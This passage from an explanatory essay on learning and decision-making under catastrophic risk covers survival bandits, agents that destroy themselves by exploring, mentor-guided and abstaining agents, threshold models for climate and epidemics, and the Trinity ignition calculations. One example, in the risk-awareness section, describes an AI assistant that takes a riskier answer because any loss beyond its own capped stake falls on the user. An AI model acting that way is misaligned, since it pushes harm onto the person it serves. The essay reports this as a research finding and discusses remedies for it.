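| Separate budgets, restarting at 8,100 units | 7.5% |

The strategy that restarted at 810 units also had the lowest survival regret. But with only 200 runs, the measured ruin rate would typically differ from a true rate of 6.4% by 1.7 percentage points, so chance could easily explain the differences among the last four rows, though not the result for Thompson sampling.

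### Putting a price on ruin

In *Survival Multiarmed Bandits with Bootstrapping Methods* (Veroutis and Godin, 2024), the player maximises the expected gain in budget minus λ times the probability of ruin, so λ works like the finite penalty K in the laboratory example. To judge an option, the player simulates 100 possible futures by drawing at random from the payoffs the option has produced so far. It then averages the results and adds a bonus if the option has had few trials.

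They tested this with eight options, 500 rounds and a starting budget of 0.5. They compared it with plain UCB and a budget-aware version that Perotto and colleagues proposed in 2022, in which the player explores more when its budget is larger.

| Strategy | Survived | Average final budget |
|---|---|---|
| UCB | 19.5% | 0.81 |
| Budget-aware UCB | 20.4% | 0.79 |
| Penalty λ = 0 | 34.6% | 1.49 |
| Penalty λ = 10 | 69.7% | 1.72 |
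| Penalty λ = 100 | 73.6% | 1.84 |
| Penalty λ = 1,000 | 74.6% | 1.74 |

Even with no penalty, simulating the future improves survival, because a ruined player earns nothing afterwards. Raising the penalty to 100 increases both survival and the average budget. Raising it further improves survival slightly but lowers the average budget.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to UCB. Its bonus is still about 1 at the end of a run, while the options' average payoffs differ by at most 0.02, so UCB chooses all eight options almost equally often. The new strategies add the same bonus to an estimated total over all remaining rounds, so the bonus distorts their choices less.

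A penalty can also fail if the agent doesn't bear the full loss. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that know the odds and act on behalf of someone else. When its budget runs low with many rounds left, such an agent becomes cautious, because going broke would make it miss those rounds. Near the end it becomes reckless instead, because any loss beyond its budget falls on the person it acts for.

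In one example, an AI assistant treats a user's satisfaction as its budget. Satisfaction is at 10, and there is time for one more answer. A moderate answer gains 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 20 otherwise, for an average gain of 7. A very detailed answer gains 10 with probability 0.95 and loses 100 otherwise, for an average gain of 4.5. But the conversation ends when satisfaction reaches zero, so the assistant can lose at most 10. With losses capped this way, the assistant calculates an average gain of 8 for the moderate answer and 9 for the detailed one, so it gives the detailed one.

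Raising the penalty for the worst outcome from 100 to 1,000 would change nothing, since the assistant's loss stops at 10 either way. Jarne Ornia and colleagues suggest rewarding an outcome that only a safer action can produce, such as the neutral reaction to a clarifying question. They also suggest making the agent plan further ahead, so that it has more to lose. The first remedy works only if the outcomes of some safe action don't overlap with those of the dangerous one.

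### Why an agent that tries everything destroys itself

A shrinking budget gives some warning, but a single act can destroy a learner outright. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved that one natural standard for good learning makes such destruction almost unavoidable. They study *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent acts, observes the result and receives a reward, here between 0 and 1. Much of the theory in this field assumes that the agent can reach every state from every other state, so it can recover from any mistake. Cohen and colleagues drop this assumption and allow any *computable* environment, meaning one whose probabilities a computer program could calculate.

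The *value* of an agent's behaviour is its expected future reward, with sooner rewards counting more. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every computable environment, the gap between its value and the best value available from its current position shrinks to zero with probability 1. Because the comparison is made from the agent's current position, an agent in an inescapable trap counts as optimal if nothing it could do there would be better.

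To illustrate the proof, suppose an agent keeps passing a door, opens it 50 times and then never opens it again. A second environment is identical until the 51st opening, after which the agent receives the maximum reward forever. This environment is also computable, because a program could simulate it by adding a counter to the first one. Since the agent never opens the door a 51st time, it can't tell the two environments apart and behaves the same way in both. In the second, it keeps passing up the maximum reward, so it is not optimal there. This contradicts the guarantee, so the agent must keep opening the door forever.

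The same argument applies to any computable plan, followed for any fixed number of steps, from any recognisable situation that keeps recurring. Cohen and colleagues call this the "Try Everything" lemma. It requires the "No Heaven" assumption, that no behaviour in the real environment brings the value ever closer to the maximum of 1. If the agent were already receiving almost the maximum reward, the 51st opening could offer nothing better and the agent could safely stop. They add that all known asymptotically optimal agents keep trying everything even when this assumption is false.

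Suppose a situation keeps recurring in which some plan has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent. The agent must try the plan again and again. Its chance of surviving is at most 37% after 100 attempts and at most 0.004% after 1,000. It can escape only if such opportunities stop coming. So, with probability 1, any event, including the agent's own destruction, eventually either happens or becomes inaccessible. A slightly weaker result holds for agents that become optimal only on average over time.

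Cohen and colleagues call an agent that can no longer destroy itself *incapacitated*, because a capable agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of freedom before self-destruction became impossible. But their definition also covers an agent that loses no ability and becomes steadily sturdier, so that its chance of dying in each attempt shrinks towards zero. Self-destruction would then not count as accessible, because an accessible event's probability must stay above some fixed level at recurring opportunities. The theorem also sets no limit on how long destruction takes, so it might happen too late to matter.

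Choosing experiments by expected information gain does not protect an agent from destruction. BayesExp and Inq, two of the three main agents known to be asymptotically optimal, explore by taking the actions they expect to learn most from, and both end up destroyed or incapacitated. So does the third, which explores by Thompson sampling.

An agent can avoid this fate by giving up the guarantee. AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises expected reward over all computable environments, may stop exploring when another attempt no longer seems worth the risk. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified agent that has two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown time, which may never come, and 1 from then on. The agent starts with a 25% probability that the second action already gives 1 and a 50% probability that it never will. It discounts future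 rewards by 10% per step.

Trying the second action once at the start is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if an attempt at step 100 fails, the probability that the action will never yield reward rises to about 99%. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent does better to stop trying. If the action starts yielding reward at step 150, the agent will miss half the possible reward for the rest of its life. Cohen and colleagues consider this kind of caution reasonable. As a child, one of them wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and it bothered him that he could never safely find out.

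### The Heaven or Hell problem

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) describes an even simpler form of the obstacle, called the "Heaven or Hell problem" following earlier work by Plaut and colleagues. An agent has two actions, one bringing unlimited reward and the other unlimited harm, and has no way to tell which is which. Adding a harmless third action would not solve the problem, because an agent that always chose it might be giving up unlimited reward.

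Any useful guarantee therefore needs a further assumption. The simplest is that the agent knows in advance which actions are dangerous, but then it has nothing left to learn about the danger.

Another common assumption is that the agent has a safe fallback that does better than the required minimum. For example, a company might have to earn at least 9 per day on average and have an established method that reliably earns 10. If a new method can lose at most 90 in a day, trying it for a day costs at most 100 compared with the established one. The company can then try it on one day in 100 and still meet its target. If the possible loss has no limit, the company can never afford a trial. This approach therefore requires a known limit on harm, and someone who considers a fatal outcome infinitely bad would not accept such a limit.

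### Learning from a mentor

Cohen and colleagues designed an agent, Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee usually takes the action with the highest expected reward according to its own beliefs, but from time to time it lets the mentor choose and learns from what happens. The mentor could be a human or a system that people already trust. The mentor doesn't need to be good at the task, but must avoid whatever the designers fear.

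Mentee starts with a prior over possible environments and another over the mentor's possible habits. It estimates how much it would learn about both from watching the mentor for m steps. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control:

```
chance of deferring = Σ over m ≥ 1, Σ over k from 0 to m − 1, of
                      1/(m²(m + 1)) × min(1, (η/m) × G(m, k))
```

G(m, k) is the information that Mentee expected, k steps ago, to gain from m steps of mentoring. The number η controls how readily Mentee defers. The weights add up to 1, so the result is always a valid probability. Including recent estimates keeps the chance of deferring up long enough that Mentee may complete a whole stretch of mentoring, which matters because some lessons take many steps to learn.

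Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, Mentee's chance of deferring to the mentor falls to zero and its long-run performance is at least as good as the mentor's. The first result assumes that Mentee starts with a finite amount of uncertainty. If its chance of deferring kept returning above some fixed level, it would expect to gain an infinite amount of information in total, which is impossible. The second result holds because Mentee's predictions about following the mentor and about its own behaviour become accurate, so it would notice if the mentor's way were better and adopt it. The proof assumes that the true environment and the mentor's true habits are among the possibilities Mentee considers, and that Mentee doesn't give ever more weight to the distant future.

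Neither result guarantees that Mentee survives. It explores only through the mentor, but it could still destroy itself while pursuing what it mistakenly believes to be a high reward. Cohen and colleagues also point out that a mentor may avoid some dangerous actions only because they are complicated and unfamiliar, and so couldn't warn the agent against them.

An earlier agent by Kosoy is more restrictive, taking an action in a state only after seeing the mentor take it there. This gives a stronger guarantee, a finite total loss, if the mentor always has some chance of choosing the best action. But it requires a limited number of states that the agent can fully observe and revisit. In the environments that Cohen and colleagues allow, an agent may never see the same state twice.

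Mentee was tested on a 10-by-10 grid with walls, reward dispensers and traps. An agent that fell into a trap received a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than its mentor and more than Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq, all of which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps. An agent can therefore outperform a clumsy mentor with only occasional help, though Mentee wasn't tested with a mentor who overlooks some of the traps.

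Cohen and colleagues compare mentoring to raising a child. Parents accept that a child may break an arm, but they try to keep the child's surroundings safe enough to prevent injuries the child can't recover from, such as a broken neck. By the time the parents stop supervising, the child should know which unfamiliar things are too dangerous to investigate. Humanity has no such mentor for risks that nobody has faced.

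### Abstaining in unfamiliar situations

Liaw and Plaut's agent has no mentor. In each round, it receives n numbers describing its situation. It can *abstain*, for a reward of 0, or *commit*, which means following a policy it already has. Committing gives a reward of at most 1 but can do unlimited harm. Abstaining doesn't reveal what committing would have done.

Two assumptions replace the mentor. The first is that committing has a positive reward in the most familiar situation. The second is that the reward for committing changes by at most L per unit of distance between two situations, so similar situations have similar rewards. Committing can therefore do only limited harm in situations close to the most familiar one.

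Their first impossibility result concerns an agent that always commits in the first round, as many bandit algorithms do. Suppose the reward for committing is 1 − L × distance from the most familiar situation, and very distant situations are common enough that the average distance is infinite, even though every single distance is finite. The agent's expected loss in the first round is then infinite, and nothing it learns later can make up for it. To avoid this, the agent needs to check how unfamiliar the situation is before committing.

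But the second result shows that caution is not always enough. It uses a finite version of the Heaven or Hell problem that lasts T rounds, with every situation at distance T. The reward for committing is either always 1 or always 1 − LT. Both possibilities fit the two assumptions, and each has probability one half. An agent that ever commits has an expected loss of at least (LT − 1)/2. An agent that never commits has an expected loss of T/2, because it misses a reward of 1 in every round if committing is safe. With L = 1 and 1,000 rounds, an agent that commits once might lose 999, almost as much as it could gain in the whole game. Whatever the agent does, its average loss per round doesn't shrink towards zero as the game gets longer.

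Between these extremes, an agent can learn safely by starting close to what it knows. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm defines a *trusted region* around the most familiar situation, with a radius equal to the natural logarithm of T. The agent always abstains outside this region. The algorithm divides the region into small cubes, and the agent keeps committing in a cube until the evidence shows that committing there does harm, even after allowing for random noise and differences within the cube. A single mistake in the region reduces the agent's payoff by at most roughly L times the logarithm of T, which is small compared with what the agent can earn over T rounds.

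They prove that the agent's expected regret, its shortfall compared with making the best choice in every situation, grows no faster than

```
(L + σ²) × T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1)  +  T × (share of situations outside the region)
```

Here σ measures the noise in the rewards. If situations come independently from one fixed distribution, the share outside the region shrinks to zero as T grows. The average regret per round then shrinks to zero too.

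The guarantee weakens quickly as n, the number of values needed to describe each situation, increases. The power of T is 2/3 for n = 1, 3/4 for n = 2 and 11/12 for n = 10. The logarithmic factor weakens it further. An agent that always abstained would lose at most 1 per round, or T in total. If L + σ² and the hidden constant are both 1 and no situation falls outside the region, the guarantee beats this only after about 25 million rounds for n = 1 and about 10^20 rounds for n = 2. The algorithm may do much better in practice, but the theorem guarantees little when n is large.

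Liaw and Plaut also acknowledge that no error in their model is absolutely irreparable. The agent can earn back any finite loss if the game is long enough, so the trusted region can grow as the game's length T increases. A fatal outcome would end the game and leave no chance to recover. They suggest studying inescapable traps as an alternative.

The agent also has to know L in advance. If L is too low, the agent may trust situations that are far more dangerous than it expects. No finite L is correct if the reward drops suddenly at some point, as at the edge of a cliff. Good results short of the edge then give the agent no reason to think the next step is safe.

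## Approaching an unknown threshold: ice sheets and epidemics

Enough warming could set off an irreversible melting of the Greenland ice sheet, and enough infections at once could overwhelm a country's hospitals, but nobody knows how much warming or how many infections that would take. Economists model such dangers with a *stock*, a quantity that builds up over time, such as greenhouse gases in the air or the number of infected people. A catastrophe follows if the stock passes a threshold, and the planner who controls the stock doesn't know where the threshold is. Each rise to an untried level is therefore an experiment that brings some benefit, such as more production, but may cross the threshold.

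An ice sheet's collapse may take decades to become apparent, so people can cross the threshold that triggers it without knowing.

### A constant danger or a hidden edge

Many economists model catastrophes with a *hazard rate*, the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. In these models the hazard rate depends only on the present stock. A country that reached a given stock yesterday therefore faces the same danger as one that has held it for fifty years, and the planner learns nothing from a century without a catastrophe. Under such a model the catastrophe eventually happens, and the planner can only delay it or make it less severe by reducing the stock.

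Other economists assume that a catastrophe occurs as soon as the stock crosses a fixed but unknown threshold. If it hasn't occurred yet, every level reached so far is safe. Tsur and Zemel, in *Resource Exploitation, Biodiversity Loss and Ecological Events*, point out that a planner in this case can avoid all risk by going no further. But if chance events such as disease or bad weather can trigger the catastrophe, no policy is completely safe.

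In an invented example, a catastrophe occurs if a country's total carbon emissions cross a threshold that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. Each unit emitted is worth 1, and the catastrophe causes a loss of 75 regardless of the emissions total. If emissions have reached Q without crossing the threshold, the next unit has a 1/(100 − Q) chance of crossing it, so the expected loss from that unit is 75/(100 − Q). This equals 1 when Q is 25. A planner who starts at 10 should therefore go up to 25 and stop. A planner who starts at 60 should stay there, because another unit has an expected loss of about 1.9, while removing carbon would give up benefits without making anyone safer.

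The best final level thus depends on where the planner starts. Tsur and Zemel (1996), in *Accounting for global warming risks*, found this for atmospheric pollution. If pollution starts within a certain range, the planner should hold it where it is. If it starts outside that range, the planner should move it to the nearest end. A planner who ignores the risk of a catastrophe would head for the same level from any starting point.

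### The legacy of the past

Hazard-rate models treat the catastrophe as already on its way, while models with an immediate catastrophe treat it as certain that it has been avoided so far. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, allow for the possibilities in between. In their model, the stock triggers the catastrophe by crossing an unknown threshold, but the catastrophe comes only after a random delay, and the planner never observes the trigger. Liski and Salanié compare the planner to a skater on ice that gets thinner away from the shore. The ice cracks some time before it breaks, and a skater who has turned back before it breaks is closer to land when it does.

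They define the *legacy* of the past as the probability that past levels of the stock have already triggered the catastrophe, given that it has not yet happened. Suppose the threshold is again equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, the planner knows that level 10 is safe, and the stock jumps to 20. The threshold must lie between 10 and 100, so the chance that the jump crossed it is 10/90, or 1 in 9. If the delay is exponential with an average of 10 years, a catastrophe that is under way has a chance of e^(−t/10) of not having happened after t years. By Bayes' rule:

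```
legacy after t quiet years = (1/9) e^(−t/10) / [ 8/9 + (1/9) e^(−t/10) ]
```

The older models would assign very different probabilities to the same situation:

| Chance that a catastrophe is under way | Just after the jump | After 10 quiet years | After 30 quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard-rate model | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Unknown threshold, no delay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unknown threshold, delay averaging 10 years | 11.1% | 4.4% | 0.6% |

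The legacy depends on when the stock rose as well as how far. For a rise from 10 to 20, the legacy today would be 4.4% if the whole rise had come ten years ago, 7.3% if it had been spread evenly over the last ten years, and 11.1% if it had all come today.

Quiet years are evidence only about whether past steps crossed the threshold. If the threshold is above 20, a further rise to 30 has a 1 in 8 chance of crossing it, however long the planner waits. Waiting slightly raises the estimated risk of the next step. Just after the jump to 20, the chance that a rise to 30 would trigger the catastrophe is 11.1%, because the jump may have triggered it already. After 30 quiet years, the chance is 12.4%. Delay therefore provides little of the quasi-option value that can justify postponing an irreversible step.

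### Two target levels

Liski and Salanié calculate where the planner would want the stock to settle under two opposite assumptions about the past. Q_E is the level at which the planner would stop experimenting if they knew that no catastrophe was under way. Q_D is the level the planner would aim for if they knew that one was under way.

Let g(Q) be the net gain from raising the stock slightly above Q, leaving aside any catastrophe. Let D(Q) be the damage if the catastrophe happens when the stock is Q, and D′(Q) the extra damage from one more unit. Let h(Q) be the chance that one more unit crosses the threshold, given that the threshold is higher than Q. With a discount rate r and a delay that averages 1/λ years, the targets satisfy

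```
Q_E:   g(Q) = λ/(λ + r) × h(Q) × D(Q)
Q_D:   g(Q) = λ/(λ + r) × D′(Q)
```

The factor λ/(λ + r) discounts the damage because it comes later. With an average delay of 10 years and a discount rate of 2.5%, the factor is 0.8. A planner who believes the past was safe worries about a small probability of causing the whole damage D, while one who believes the catastrophe is already coming worries only about making it worse.

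In the carbon example, the loss of 75 is worth 60 at the time of the trigger, so Q_E is the level at which 60/(100 − Q) equals 1, which is 40. The delay alone raises the stopping point from 25 to 40. Q_D is infinite because the damage is the same at every level, so a planner who knows the catastrophe is coming has no reason to stop emitting.

### Fatalism when retreat would save little

Q_E is below Q_D when the damage doesn't depend much on the stock at the time of the catastrophe. For a planner who starts below both, Liski and Salanié prove that the stock should never fall and should settle somewhere from Q_E to Q_D. If the legacy when the stock stops rising is π, the stopping level satisfies

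```
g(Q) = λ/(λ + r) × [ (1 − π) × h(Q) × D(Q) + π × D′(Q) ]
```

A higher legacy at that point goes with a higher final stock, because a catastrophe that is already under way cannot be triggered again. The planner then has more reason to take the benefits available before it arrives. In the carbon example, let π be the legacy, the probability that the catastrophe is already under way. Another unit does harm only if it is not, so the unit's expected harm falls from 60/(100 − Q) to (1 − π) × 60/(100 − Q). The planner stops at 40 + 60π, which is 52 if the legacy is 20%.

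The speed of emissions therefore affects how much the planner should emit in total. A planner who starts at 10 with no legacy and can emit at most 1.24 units a year will have a legacy of 20% at 52, and should stop there. At half that speed, the planner should stop at about 46, because there has been more time to see that earlier steps were safe. Liski and Salanié prove that, for carbon budgets of this kind, a higher initial legacy never reduces the best total. Above some critical legacy the planner should never stop, although this makes the catastrophe certain.

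They find the same fatalism in a model of an epidemic. The planner can slow infections through social distancing, which reduces production. Too many infections may cause the health system to collapse after a delay. In one simulation, a collapse would cut production by 5% and triple the expected future deaths, discounted to the present, for each person infected at the time. If no collapse were possible, the planner would aim for 300 infections, in the model's units. Q_E is 50 and Q_D is 110. Starting from 32 infections, the planner lets the number grow as fast as possible and then stabilises it between 50 and 110, at a higher level if the initial legacy is higher. The legacy keeps rising as infections grow, because the planner tries new levels faster than the old ones can be confirmed safe.

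Extinction is equally bad whatever the stock, which seems to favor fatalism, but the size of the loss also matters. Suppose the catastrophe in the carbon example causes a loss of 1,000 instead of 75. For a planner at level 20, the next unit is worth only 1 and adds an expected loss of 10 × (1 − π). The planner should therefore stop at once unless the legacy π, the probability that the catastrophe is already coming, is above 90%.

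### Retreat and return when the damage depends on the stock

Q_E is above Q_D when a smaller stock would make the catastrophe much less harmful. For example, fewer people die in a collapse of the health system if fewer are infected when it happens. In this case, a higher legacy makes the planner more cautious at first, and the planner may cut the stock sharply. As time passes without a catastrophe, the legacy shrinks, and so does the reason to keep the stock low. Liski and Salanié prove that a planner who starts below Q_E eventually settles there, and that one who starts above Q_E, at the highest level yet reached, eventually returns to that starting level. The legacy therefore affects the stock's path but not its final level. The result assumes that the planner wouldn't do better by raising the stock until the catastrophe is certain.

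The first rise to 50 could have crossed an unknown threshold, but if the stock then falls to 30, returning to 50 cannot cross a new one.

The carbon example shows this too if the fixed loss of 75 becomes a loss of 5 for every unit in the stock when the catastrophe happens. Q_E is then 20. Suppose the stock has just jumped from 10 to 50, which makes the legacy 44%, and removing a unit costs 1. A planner who removes one unit now and emits it again a year later loses 0.025 through the delay. If c is the chance of a catastrophe during the year, the planner also loses c on average, because emitting the unit has no benefit after a catastrophe. Removing the unit saves an average of 5c in damage, so it is worthwhile if 4c is more than 0.025, or c is above about 0.6%. A catastrophe that is under way has roughly a 10% chance of happening in any given year, so the planner should keep the stock low while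 the legacy is above about 6%. The legacy takes about 25 years without a catastrophe to fall from 44% to that level. The planner should then return the stock to 50 but no higher, because the next unit would have an expected cost of about 4.

Liski and Salanié's epidemic simulations follow the same pattern when the planner cares mainly about preventing deaths. With infections starting at 230, the planner orders a complete lockdown, relaxes it gradually as the legacy falls, and then lets infections return to 230. A higher initial legacy makes the lockdown longer and the return slower. This resembles the "hammer and dance" policies proposed for Covid-19, in which looser controls follow a strict lockdown. In the simulations, however, the planner relaxes the rules because of what it has learned from the quiet period.

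Two planners with the same values and the same number of infections might therefore rationally do opposite things. A planner should lock down if infections have just surged, but can let them rise if they have been at that level for a long time.

Liski and Salanié suggest that beliefs about the legacy could explain why similar Nordic countries responded differently to Covid-19. Sweden's state epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell, argued that the virus was essentially impossible to contain, and Sweden kept its restrictions fairly light. Finland and Norway acted early and strictly, apparently hoping to prevent a catastrophe. By late 2022, exposure to the virus and immunity had converged across these countries, and their excess deaths over three years were similar.

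This explanation combines results that hold under different conditions. Believing that a catastrophe is under way makes a planner less cautious only when Q_E is below Q_D, and different legacies then lead to different final levels. Planners reach the same final level when Q_E is above Q_D, but in that case Tegnell's belief would have called for a stricter lockdown. The countries may have held different beliefs about the legacy, but the model does not explain the policies and the outcomes at the same time.

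### Planners who see the stock but not its history

A planner needs to know the whole history of the stock to calculate the legacy, and later governments may not know that history. Guillouet and Martimort (2024), in *Acting in the Darkness*, study a series of decision-makers who each act briefly and then hand over to the next. In their model, the stock can never fall, and passing an unknown threshold raises the rate at which a catastrophe arrives. The stock does no other harm, so a decision-maker who was sure of having passed the threshold would do whatever brings the most benefit today.

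If later decision-makers can observe past actions, they can follow the best possible path. When a predecessor has raised the stock more than planned, they see that the threshold is more likely to have been crossed already, and they become less cautious. If they can observe only the present stock, they assume that everyone before them followed the usual rule, so an unplanned rise doesn't make them as pessimistic as it should. Each decision-maker takes this into account and raises the stock less than would be ideal. Small past increases make it seem unlikely that anyone has crossed the threshold, which justifies further caution.

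Guillouet and Martimort see this as a possible foundation for the precautionary principle, though in their model the caution is excessive. They report, from simulations they describe but do not show, that the welfare loss is small and that the two paths differ mainly at the beginning. Their conclusion is less reassuring in *Institutional Design for Environmental Acts* (2026), where officials observe the stock but hold biased beliefs. Delegating decisions to these officials reduces welfare. A cap on early actions can improve it, but only if the officials would otherwise do too much at the start.

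The 2026 version of *Acting in the Darkness* uses an example to show how quickly survival can restore caution. There is a 90% chance that the planner has already passed the threshold and a 10% chance that it lies 10 units ahead. If the planner has passed it, catastrophes arrive at an average rate of one per period. The best action for the current period alone is 2. The planner starts at 1.85, while someone who knows that the threshold is ahead would choose 0.59. After about five quiet periods, the chance that the planner has passed the threshold falls to about 6%, and the planner becomes more cautious than the person who knows it is ahead. In both this example and the lockdown simulations, survival makes a coming catastrophe less likely. Here, that gives the planner something to protect again, whereas in the lockdown simulations the planner relaxes because there is no longer a need to prepare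 for a collapse.

### Generations with different interests

Decision-makers may also disagree because they live at different times. In *Intergenerational experimentation and catastrophic risk* (Pitsuwan, 2022), each generation lives for two periods and decides when young whether to use a risky technology. The technology is either always safe or dangerous. If it is dangerous, each use has a fixed chance of causing a catastrophe that harms both young and old. Only the young who use it benefit. The model has no stock and no delay, but each use without a catastrophe makes the next generation more confident that the technology is safe.

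This can lead to too much experimentation or too little. A generation that expects its successors to use the technology anyway may take the benefit first, since it will face the danger in old age whatever it does. But a generation may also hold back because a successful trial would encourage its successors to take risks that it would face in old age.

In Pitsuwan's model, each generation uses the technology if the probability that it is dangerous is below some limit. Many limits are stable, meaning that a generation does best by following the same limit as the others. Suppose the benefit is a tenth of the damage per period, and each use of a dangerous technology has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe that lasts one period. Pitsuwan's formulas then give the following limits. The discount factor is the weight on the next period relative to the present one.

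| Discount factor | Stable limits for selfish generations | Best limit for all generations together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16% to 27% | 14% |
| 0.8 | 14% to 33% | 25% |
| 0.95 | 14% to 38% | 54% |

With a discount factor of 0.5, selfish generations always experiment too much, because they ignore the harm to the old. At 0.95 they always experiment too little, because they ignore what later generations would learn. They can behave as a planner would want only at 0.8. Giving the old some political power reduces overuse, but if young and old have equal power, society always experiments too little.

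These results depend on society being able to recover. If the damage is permanent and the discount factor is 0.95, the best limit drops from 54% to 5%, while the stable limits are between 8% and 14%, so selfish generations experiment too much. Greater patience favours experimenting when the catastrophe is temporary because the lesson lasts longer than the damage, which it doesn't when the damage is permanent.

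### Early signs and other omissions

The greatest simplification in Liski and Salanié's model is that the planner learns nothing until the catastrophe happens. Real planners can measure how fast an ice sheet is thinning or how many hospital beds are free. Such measurements could give warning, and even the absence of a warning would be informative. Suppose that just after the jump to 20, a survey would find signs of trouble with probability 80% if a catastrophe were under way and 5% if not. A survey that found no signs would reduce the legacy from 11.1% to 2.6%, a drop that would otherwise take more than 15 quiet years. One that found signs would raise it to 67%.

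Signs that a threshold is near but not yet crossed would be more valuable still, because the planner could approach in small steps and pause after each one to look for them. In the model, such pauses are of little use, since the planner learns nothing from them about the next step. Guillouet and Martimort cite work that relaxes this assumption. Lemoine and Traeger's planner learns about the threshold from how the climate responds, while Crépin and Nævdal add a measure of stress that must itself pass a threshold before the system changes.

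Liski and Salanié also assume that nothing can stop or slow a catastrophe once it is triggered, so retreating only limits the damage. If cutting the stock soon enough could stop the collapse, retreating early would be more valuable, and fatalism would be harder to defend even when the damage doesn't depend on the stock.

The calculations also rely on knowing the delay. With an exponential delay, a catastrophe that is under way has the same chance of happening each year until it does, so every quiet year makes it less likely that one is under way. If the average delay were 100 years instead of 10, the legacy in the worked example would still be 8.5% after 30 quiet years. If the collapse always took at least 30 years to appear, the legacy would still be 11.1%, because the planner would have learned nothing from those years.

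## The first nuclear test and the particle colliders

Emissions can rise a little at a time, with pauses to look for signs of trouble. Before the first atomic bomb was exploded, in the Trinity test in New Mexico in July 1945, scientists had to calculate whether it might ignite all the air on Earth, because they could not test that risk on a small scale first. Physicists faced a similar problem in 1999, when people began to ask whether a new particle collider could destroy the planet.

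### Could a bomb ignite the air?

In 1942, Edward Teller raised the possibility with a group of about eight physicists in Berkeley that a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide fast enough can react and release energy. If a bomb made the air hot enough, these reactions might heat the surrounding air and cause more reactions, until the whole atmosphere burned. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon head the Los Alamos laboratory, took the idea to his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile, Hans Bethe worked through the problem and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely", as he recalled in a 1991 interview that Horgan transcribes in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

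Teller later gave the problem to Emil Konopinski. Teller, Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a report, LA-602, in August 1946, a year after the test, but Bethe insisted that the matter had been clear beforehand.

The report compares the energy that burning air would gain with the energy it would lose. The reactions throw out fast particles, which heat the surrounding nuclei. The nuclei pass some of this energy to electrons, and the electrons give it off as radiation. Air is so transparent to this radiation that nearly all of it escapes. The fire can spread only if the reactions produce energy faster than the air loses it, which means that this ratio must fall below 1:

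```
safety factor = energy lost per second / energy gained per second
```

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react at such temperatures, so Konopinski's group exaggerated the danger by assuming that every close encounter between two nuclei causes a reaction. Even so, they found that the losses would exceed the gains at every temperature. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that no self-propagating chain of reactions "is likely to be started".

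The safety factor falls as the temperature rises, reaching a narrow margin of about 1.6 at roughly a hundred billion degrees. But only bombs far larger than any then under consideration could heat enough air to that temperature. In such a large fireball, the escaping radiation would also take more energy from the electrons.

The group acknowledged that air might burn in a more complicated way than the one they had analysed. Their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, so they thought further work highly desirable. They also warned that even a fire that died out within a few hundred metres might cause catastrophic radioactive contamination worldwide.

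Later work supported their conclusion. In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Livermore laboratory calculated that no nuclear explosion could set off a runaway reaction in the air or the oceans. For such a reaction to occur in the oceans, the water would need about twenty times as much heavy hydrogen as it has, and the explosion would need to release 20 million megatons of energy.

### What the Trinity test could teach

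The scientists ran the test to find out whether the bomb worked. Bethe told Horgan that his only worry that day was that a part he had helped design would fail and the test would fizzle.

The test could not have given a useful warning that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere, because nobody would have survived that result. It added almost none of this risk if leaders were going to drop the bomb on a city anyway, but it carried the full risk if they were willing to give the bomb up. A proxy experiment, such as measuring in a laboratory how readily nitrogen nuclei react, was a safer way to study the danger. Konopinski's group was still asking for such measurements in 1946.

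### Compton's three in a million

Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds the argument about the atmosphere convincing but notes that it includes no estimate of the probability of disaster, or results from which to derive one. Yet Kent reports that Compton, in an interview the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959, said he had decided to stop the test if the chance of a global catastrophe proved greater than three in a million. The calculations reportedly put it slightly lower.

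Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is a ninth of three in a million. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so the higher risk amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths and the lower to almost 800.

Bethe rejected the story but gave two different explanations for it. In 1976 he wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. In 2000 he told Kent, through a colleague, that Compton had made up the number and that it was far too large. He also said that Compton had never seen the calculations. Kent doubts that Buck misunderstood, because Compton apparently never corrected a story that made him look reckless. If Compton did give the figure, it suggests the highest risk he thought acceptable in wartime, but it is not evidence of the actual danger.

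### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954, American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. They had predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) traces the error to a model that left out the nuclear process that supplied most of the energy. The designers made this mistake even though they understood the relevant theory and knew that the stakes were high.

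Bravo's yield was between 1.9 and 3.8 times the prediction, and an error that large could exceed a safety factor of 1.6. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Bravo designers were making their best estimate, while Konopinski's group deliberately exaggerated the danger. But the mistake in 1954 was leaving a reaction out of the model, and exaggerating the known reactions gives no protection against that.

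### What a collider might do

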